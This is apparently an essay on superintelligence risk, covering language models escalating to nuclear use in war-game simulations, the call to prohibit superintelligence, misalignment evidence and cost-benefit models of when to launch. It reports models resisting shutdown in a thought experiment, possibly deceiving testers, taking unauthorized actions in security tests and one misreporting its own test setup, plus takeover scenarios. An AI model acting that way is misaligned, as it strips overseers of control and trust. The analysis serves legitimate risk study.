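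In the tournament's most peaceful game, GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance. The game lasted 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and Alpha lost a little territory. It was the only game in which neither side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use. Payne accurately describes the play as a stalemate produced by mutual passivity, but for the people living in the two countries, it would have been the best result of all 21 games.

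Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine trained on war games might win on points while losing the country. Payne's models were not trained on his game, but a few pages of instructions were enough to produce the same result. Touchent's experiment is a clearer example. In one version, Alpha held 55 percent of a resource and Beta 10 percent, so Alpha would have won anyway. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent. One of Claude's explanations was that launching removed all uncertainty at no risk.

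When prompted in Japanese, the same model never launched in that situation, and it often mentioned moral consequences or millions of lives, which were not in the prompt. Even with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese cut the launch rate from 93 percent to 37 percent. The model could take the victims into account, but whether it did depended on an incidental detail, the language it reasoned in.

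A government that picked its adviser by the results of Payne's tournament would pick Claude Sonnet 4, which won the most games and threatened cities most often. It would have some reason to reject a restrained adviser, because GPT-5.2 lost territory whenever it showed restraint and its rival didn't. But if two rival governments both reason this way, each gets an adviser that escalates. Chupilkin's players faced the same problem. In nearly half of the wars in the basic version of the game, both sides attacked at once, an outcome that both ranked below peace. They did better when they could talk to each other, so being able to reassure a rival may help a country more than being able to surprise one.

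Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Payne notes that nobody proposes handing those decisions to language models. But militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and its advice can shape people's choices. In TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, the nuclear-policy researcher Tong Zhao says that very short timelines may give military planners stronger reasons to rely on AI. Short timelines also turned GPT-5.2 from the most restrained player into one that used nuclear weapons in every game. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis to the same model five times, it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice in 24 percent of cases, an inconsistency that a leader with ten minutes to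 decide would probably miss by asking only once.

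## The call to prohibit superintelligence

Keeping a human in charge of a decision helps only if that person can still judge what the machine is doing. Many AI researchers doubt that people could do this with a machine much more capable than themselves, and in October 2025 some of them called for a ban on building such a machine.

### The statement and its signers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including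 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers who seldom agree on much else. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award, signed alongside Stuart Russell. So did Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, several evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The organizers were trying to reach President Trump's supporters while his White House was reducing limits on AI, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The range of signers shows the worry isn't partisan, though few of them are experts on AI.

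The institute defined superintelligence in two ways. The preamble to the statement describes AI that far outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most." A machine that far outperformed everyone at three-quarters of these tasks would be banned only under the press release's definition. Current models' abilities are so uneven across tasks that the choice of definition could determine when a ban took effect.

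Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Drug companies must similarly show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. But regulators can examine trials of the actual medicine, whereas scientists would have to agree about a machine that nobody had built. The statement also leaves open who would decide that a consensus existed, and in which countries the public would have to agree.

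The institute released a US poll with the statement. Of those polled, 64 percent said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent, which would include people with no opinion. The 64 percent is a better measure of support for the ban, although the poll was published by campaigners for it.

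### The argument for a ban

The statement lists dangers, from lost jobs to extinction, without arguing for them. The usual argument for the worst of them has four premises:

1. Machines will become better than people in most strategic settings.
2. A party that is much less capable than another loses control of its own future.
3. The machines' goals may not be ours.
4. Nobody could correct the mistake afterward.

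If all four are true, building such machines before anyone knows how to give them the right goals would be reckless.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied this danger for more than two decades, defends a stronger version. MIRI argues in *The Problem* (2024) that the machines are "very likely" to have the wrong goals, and it expects building superintelligence with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. It expects such a machine to pursue goals persistently, because developers want machines that can finish long, difficult tasks, which requires working around obstacles. Developers can't write the goals in directly, because training rewards behavior and keeps whatever internal workings produced it. A machine with the wrong goals would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering.

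### How near superintelligence is

MIRI argues that there is no reason for machine progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, but developers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI notes that Go programs took only a year to progress from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing a match to the best.

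Go also provides a counterexample, since Pelrine, an amateur, repeatedly beat a superhuman program by building rings of stones. Some contests, such as matching pennies, limit how well any player can do, however intelligent. But most things people compete over leave much more room for better play.

Machines made major progress in mathematics in 2026. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems.

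The same generation of models fell short at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having been given many examples of Epoch's house style.

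Newer models did no better at finishing whole tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

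One likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof but can't check whether a research plan is good. A model can therefore practice on millions of math problems and learn from every result, much as Ataraxos learned Stratego. But neither result reveals much about outsmarting people, because theorems and charts don't involve an opponent who responds. The more relevant evidence is mixed. Machines are ahead at Stratego and at persuasion in text, while their bargaining ranges from excellent to hopeless.

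One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, excluding dealing with other people.

These gaps may close quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a freelance project well enough for a paying client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent managed 2.5 percent of projects when the index first appeared, and that Fable 5 later managed 15.8 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi puts the range of uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and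 says AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. In 1965 Good called this kind of loop, in which machines design better machines, an "intelligence explosion".

An essay in the magazine Persuasion, written against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, disputes both how intelligence is measured and the idea that machines could improve themselves in a loop. It treats intelligence as a subjective judgment, more like beauty than height, and points out that passing the bar exam doesn't make a machine a lawyer. Epoch's results support the point about exams. But the argument for a ban requires only that machines get better results than people in enough of the contests that matter, not that intelligence has a single scale.

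The essay's other objection is that real-world processes of improvement nearly always stop eventually. That is probably true of AI too, but the stopping point could be far above human ability, as it was in Stratego. According to Zvi, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Nobody can reliably predict when superintelligence might arrive. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year if trends continue. Epoch's results are good evidence that no public AI model was superintelligent in November 2026, but weak evidence about 2028, because a model that meets 82 percent of a standard may be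 one or two versions away from meeting all of it.

### What happened to the gorillas

Stuart Russell illustrates the loss of control with gorillas. Humans and gorillas share an ancestor, but humans became much more intelligent. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Most of the harm to gorillas was incidental, since people who clear a forest for farmland usually have nothing against gorillas.

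The comparison has an obvious weakness, because developers design and test AI and own its off switch, whereas gorillas had no such control over people. That should be a large advantage. Wiener answered that an off switch is useless to an operator who doesn't know when to press it, and the makers' advantage shrinks as they understand less of what they have made.

A second objection is that the cleverest people don't run the world. Presidents and generals give orders to advisers who are more intelligent than they are, and Wiener's Roman kept his Greek philosopher as a slave. But the Roman was backed by an army and a legal system whose members were about as capable as the philosopher. A machine could also run in thousands of copies and recruit people to help it. Present models change minds better than champion debaters, although most of the effect fades within months. The experiments with chess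 at odds suggest that a large enough advantage in resources can beat superior skill, but to use such an advantage, people would have to notice the contest and stay on the same side.

People might also give up control voluntarily. If a machine's decisions are better, a company that follows them will beat one that doesn't, and the same may be true of armies and governments. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes a debate in late 2026 about this kind of handover, in which many people said they did not want to give the future to AI. He argues that they lack a plan for preventing it, since every known alternative looks worse once superintelligence exists. This route to losing control is more believable than a sudden revolt because it needs no hostile machine and each step would look sensible to the person taking it.

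Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would leave most people with less control, because it would obey a particular person or group. The gorilla comparison obscures this because it treats humanity as a single party.

### Intelligence without ambition

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known case against fearing machines' goals. He argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the fear confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and a system can be very good at this without having any particular end. People combine intelligence with a drive to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Engineers design AI for other purposes, so he sees no reason to expect the same combination in it.

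Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't create a wish to rule. The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without one, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to interrupt. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Ataraxos is a small-scale example of similar behavior, since it bluffed only because bluffing won games.

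Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what people meant when they gave it a task. A superintelligence would surely understand, but it might not act on that understanding. In Japanese, one model in Touchent's nuclear game often mentioned the victims, but in English it usually launched, although it had the same knowledge in both languages.

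So the danger depends on what goals training produces. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) provides some evidence about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It concludes that severe and general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models, based partly on experience with earlier models and experiments with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong. The report also lists limitations, including that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

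METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July 2026 models was probably low, but did not accept most of the company's reasons. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to training the models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and did not carry out a full investigation.

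That reasoning is important to the argument about superintelligence because a superintelligence would, by definition, not be limited in ability. Experience with earlier models has the same weakness as Claude's forecast of GPT-5.2 in Payne's tournament. Both rely on good behavior from a time when the other side had no opportunity to misbehave, which is weak evidence of what it will do when it has one.

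The Persuasion essay expresses more confidence in oversight, because a user can click on a chatbot's "thinking" and read its deliberations. Those notes are useful but incomplete. In a study by Cosentino and colleagues, car-selling models correctly wrote down the buyer's priorities but didn't act on them when bargaining.

None of this establishes MIRI's claim that the goals will very likely be wrong. Most models do roughly what their users ask most of the time, and several have been too deferential. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes unauthorized actions its models took during security tests partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the goals may not be ours, because nobody can yet show that a highly capable model has the right ones.

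### Whether people would get a second try

Engineers normally make things safer by learning from failures. After bridges fell down and boilers exploded, they built better ones. Optimists expect AI to follow the same pattern. They think the systems will improve gradually, the weaker ones will misbehave in ways that people can survive, and developers will learn from it. Anthropic responded in this way after the 2026 incidents, changing some of its practices within about a month.

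The worry is that a repair tested on weak systems might fail on the first system strong enough to be dangerous. Each defense against the ring attack in Go failed against a new attacker, but researchers could keep trying because losing a game does no harm. If the fault were in a machine that could prevent its own repair, they might not get another try after the first failure.

This doesn't show that a mistake with superintelligence would be permanent. People might still be able to stop a flawed system that was powerful enough to do great damage, especially if it depended on them to run its power stations. The premise is most convincing if progress is fast, because there would then be little time between a system that people can correct and one they can't. METR's estimate of doubled progress is therefore as relevant to this premise as to the arrival date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated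 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Lost benefits, and whose interests the warnings serve

The Persuasion essay argues that the warnings sound much more plausible when "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity." AI could help someone design a deadly virus, but it could also help others design a vaccine against every such virus. It might help deflect an asteroid or prevent a famine after supply chains collapse. A ban that stopped the dangerous uses would stop these beneficial ones too. The essay favors testing and approving powerful systems, as governments did with cars and aviation.

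The statement's supporters say that they want the vaccines too. Several of them, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, ask developers to build controllable tools for particular problems and not to build superintelligence. This is not a complete answer, because at present the tools and superintelligence come largely from the same research. The model that proved the Riemann hypothesis also writes code and sells broken bicycles, and its developers improve all of these abilities together. A ban would therefore probably forgo some advances in medicine and science, though how many would depend on what it prohibited. The vaccine example also concerns misuse by people, not the separate danger of machines with the wrong goals. Some researchers have tried to quantify these losses and weigh them against the risk.

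Four AI researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, raised a more suspicious objection in a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. They argued that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI is already doing, such as surveillance and disinformation, and that people should look at who benefits from it. Such talk makes an AI company's product seem impressive, and the company may also welcome strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

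This was a reasonable suspicion in 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies were signing warnings themselves. It fits the 2025 statement less well, because the signers want to prohibit what those companies say they are building. A motive also doesn't show that a warning is false, and the people who call it exaggerated often have money at stake too. The point about attention is harder to dismiss, since legislators have limited time. But some remedies, such as outside testing and legal liability, would help with both kinds of harm. A declaration that the institute helped organize in March 2026 called for labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

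### Could a ban be enforced?

Inspectors would have to verify a ban on superintelligence before any superintelligence exists, so they couldn't count violations as they count missiles. Developers may not know how capable a model is until they have trained it. Companies also keep models in-house that are stronger than the ones they sell. METR learned about the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company gave it extensive private data, and much of what METR found most informative never became public.

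Computing power is the most practical thing to monitor. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which few companies make, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. A treaty could limit how much computation anyone may use for one model. That would work for a while, but the limit would have to keep falling as methods improved. Ataraxos plays Stratego better than DeepNash did, and cost a tiny fraction as much to train. If something similar happened with superintelligence, a limit strict enough to prevent the first one would not prevent later ones that needed far less computation.

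Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say the institute's efforts would slow innovation and let China take the lead, TAG24 reports. In 2023 the institute published a letter asking all laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who then founded his own AI company.

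Critics who fear losing to China assume that the first country to build a superintelligence could control it. If so, their objection is strong, because a country that obeys the ban risks being at the mercy of one that doesn't, and both have good reason to cheat. If nobody could control it, the country that built it would lose along with everyone else, so a country would give up nothing by staying out of the race, and its best policy would be to stop the others.

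Rival governments may disagree about which of these situations they are in. A government that is confident of its engineers will race even if its rival is sure that both would perish, so a treaty requires both to fear that outcome. They might do better if they talked, as the models did in Chupilkin's game. MIRI believes that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could still prevent a catastrophe. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, was less satisfied with what governments had offered by September 2026. He welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but said that the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

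### Machines that only explain, and machines that care

Some researchers accept most of the argument but hope to avoid its conclusion by building a different kind of machine. When the statement came out, Bengio said that scientists must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". At the nonprofit LawZero, he is developing his own proposal, Scientist AI, a machine meant to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it.

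Scientist AI would have two parts. One would propose theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would keep several theories in play instead of settling on a favorite. Suppose that an AI agent in a hospital wants to change a patient's dose. One theory of how the drug works, which the data make 70 percent likely, gives a 1 percent chance of serious harm. A rival theory, 30 percent likely, gives a 20 percent chance. Scientist AI would report

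$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.067$$

or about 7 percent, while a system that trusted only the better theory would report 1 percent. If the hospital had set a limit of 2 percent, Scientist AI would block the change. Bengio hopes to use it in this way as a guardrail on less trustworthy machines, and also to speed up research.

Nobody has shown that such a machine would be as useful as an agent, and if it isn't, companies will go on building agents. Nobody has shown that a very capable predictor would stay free of goals either, since developers would train it with methods like those that produced Ataraxos's unplanned bluffs. Even if it did, people could easily give it goals by repeatedly asking which action would most probably make them rich and carrying out the answer. Ataraxos's belief network only estimates where the enemy's pieces are, but the rest of the program uses those estimates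 to choose moves, and together they make a superhuman player. To work as a guardrail, Scientist AI would have to predict the consequences of a plan at least as well as the machine that devised it.

Hinton thinks people will probably not stay in charge by being stronger. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, who could ignore its crying but doesn't want to. In 2025 he therefore proposed giving machines something like a maternal instinct.

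This approach accepts that machines will surpass people and tries to make them kind. Hinton has said that he doesn't know how to do this technically, and the difficulty is the same one that METR found in Anthropic's report: developers can reward a model for behaving as if it cared, but they can't confirm that it would still behave that way when it no longer needed their approval. Even after a very long period of evolution, maternal care sometimes fails, and some mothers neglect their children.

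Even a superintelligence that looked after people could cause the losses of freedom, dignity and control that the statement's preamble names among the dangers. It could keep people safe and healthy while making all their important decisions. A good mother also overrules her child when she takes away the scissors or decides when it is bedtime, but she expects the child to grow up and take over, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

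## Calculating whether the gains justify the risk

A ban on superintelligence could forgo very large benefits. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares Good's hopes for science and imagines a century of progress in ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and restoring old people to youthful health. Some economists think incomes could grow by 10 percent a year, which would double them every 7 years, instead of every 35 at the 2 percent that Americans are used to.

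Bostrom and the Stanford economist Charles Jones have each tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction such gains would justify. Their answers range from no risk to any risk short of certain extinction, depending mainly on how much people value extra money and extra years of life, and on whose lives count.

### When to switch off a machine that makes everyone richer

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grow at a rate *g* for each year it runs. Each year it also has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years, humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*), and consumption per person has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*). The survivors then keep that standard of living forever. If *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year at that standard, with death counting as zero, expected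 wellbeing is proportional to *W*, and running the AI for longer changes it at the rate *W*′:

$$W(T)=e^{-\delta T}u(c)$$

$$W'(T)=e^{-\delta T}\left[g\,c\,u'(c)-\delta\,u(c)\right]$$

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The first term in the brackets is the gain from growth and the second is the expected loss from extinction. The best time to stop is when they are equal:

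$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. Economists typically value an American life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000.

Suppose *g* is 10 percent and *δ* is 1 percent, so the right side is 10. The AI should then run until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(*c*/*c*₀). That value reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴ times today's level, or about 55 times. Getting there takes 40 years, and the chance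 of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

Many economists assume that extra money loses its value faster. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before. If consumption, *c*, is 1 today, then wellbeing is *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, and a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, a rise of 57 percent. Under this assumption, the AI should run for only four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

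The answers differ so much because the second formula limits how high utility can go. Life today scores 6, and no amount of wealth can raise the score above 7, so people who already live well have little to gain. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, so an AI that brought unlimited wealth at once would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, which is a good reason to prefer the more cautious formula.

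Poorer people have more to gain. With a risk aversion of 2, someone living on half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. Even if the AI were twice as dangerous, with a *δ* of 2 percent, that person should want it to run for a while, though the average American should not.

### A risk nobody has measured

Jones writes that his values of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up", but the results depend heavily on them. If *δ* is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so the average American should want the AI switched off at once under either formula. At 1.5 percent, the logarithmic version allows less than seven years, instead of the 40 it allows at 1 percent. Estimates of the danger differ by far more than this, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to go ahead. The model does show that people who agree about the danger may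 still disagree about what to do, because they value wealth differently.

Another approach is to pick a maximum acceptable risk directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson chose 2 percent, which he called his "Faust parameter", arguing that AI might also save people from other dangers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because the risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he thinks their present tests can't do this. No finite set of tests covers every situation in which a model might be used, and a capable model may deceive its testers.

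### What longer lives are worth

In his second model, Jones doesn't need to guess the risk. He calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking for a given benefit, compared with a world that keeps growing at 2 percent a year. With a risk aversion of 2, the limits are:

| What the AI brings | Largest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 7.1% |
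| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 30.4% |

Halving the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In the model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, so the lower death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends almost entirely on medicine, and someone who expects AI to bring great wealth but not longer lives should accept very little risk.

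### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's argument also rests mostly on longer lives. Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but a healthy person loses nothing by refusing to play. Bostrom instead compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century if nothing changes.

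His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, they could expect around 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching gives people more expected years than never launching if

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

which is true whenever *x* is below 97 percent. If it gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent.

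The 97 percent figure treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, and some of his later models value extra years somewhat less. He rejects the stronger view that a life is full at around seventy, a view he says would justify much longer delays. He thinks that view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it provides little evidence of what the nine-hundredth year would be worth.

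### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery in the hope of finding a better surgeon. Jones left this option out of his models. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in the code, found cases in which some pause was best.

Bostrom makes the timing his main subject. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies while waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

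$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and the formula gives 19 percent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
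|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch sooner, because if a year of research removes only 1 percent of the risk, most people who wait will die before the launch becomes much safer. That conclusion depends on how much the distant future counts. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent annually, the recommended wait at a starting risk of 50 percent rises from zero to 29 years. It returns to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now.

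The pace of safety work will probably vary. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system, but before anyone uses it widely. In one scenario, the system already exists, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. He recommends a pause of 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. Each pause ends exactly when he assumed progress would slow down, so the recommendations mostly reflect his guesses about the pace of research.

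Bostrom sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it. In some scenarios he would speed up the early work to reach the productive pause sooner. Hurrying makes sense only if it doesn't make the system more dangerous, for example by setting off a race in which developers skip precautions.

He also models what to do when nobody knows the risk. The decision-maker starts by considering seven possible risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 20 percent of the time. The decision-maker launches early after a run of passes and waits longer after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to just over 5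 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

Waiting for evidence is a sensible response to ignorance, and better than choosing a date in advance. But Bostrom imagines tests that a model can't fool, and a model might fool real ones. Even if it couldn't, following this policy would mean accepting a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom doesn't think his results settle what governments should do. A badly run pause could push research into secret military programs or less careful countries, or a temporary halt could become permanent. He would regard a permanent halt as a disaster too, since everyone would go on dying.

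### One operation on eight billion patients

Launching a superintelligence would affect even people who didn't want it, whereas a heart patient can decide whether to have an operation. People's interests also differ. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with five years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to be less patient than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier.

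Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent". He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing the passengers. The passengers would refuse, but the driver would at least have asked them. Häggström grants that the medical rule of individual consent can't apply unchanged, because one refusal among eight billion people would stop any large project. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That would require well-informed voters and elections in which the risks of AI were a central issue, and he sees neither at present.

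In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that a calculation can inform a choice no matter who makes it. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. A defender of an early launch could add that the people who die during a delay didn't consent to it either. That is true, but most people see a difference between failing to cure someone and exposing them to a new danger, and a calculation of expected life-years leaves that difference out.

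People might also refuse the gamble if asked. Häggström guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but a limit below 1 percent is more plausible than one of 97 percent.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived happily until they died, nothing would be lost by his measure, yet one of his readers is confident that nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe. The same reader objects that earlier generations, reasoning as Bostrom does, would have risked humanity's whole future for a slim hope of immortality. Another critic, Jan Kulveit, points out that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves.

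Bostrom replies that this standpoint is only one part of a complicated ethical question, though worth working out separately. In 2003 he examined another part and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. One reader defended the new paper by doubting that most people care much about distant generations. The reader cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly. That is some evidence of what people's priorities are, but it doesn't show that those priorities are right.

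Counting future people makes the expected loss from a risk of extinction much larger. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. But he thinks the case for caution doesn't need such figures, because the people alive today are reason enough to be careful.

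Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival might not want to delay superintelligence forever, because other things could also destroy humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those dangers against the risk from AI. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. Suppose the other dangers add up to 0.1 percent a year and a successful superintelligence would remove them. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1 percent. If the other dangers total 1 percent a year, the best delay is about eight years and the risk at launch is 9 percent. Bostrom's formula for living people gave a delay of eight months and a risk of 19 percent.

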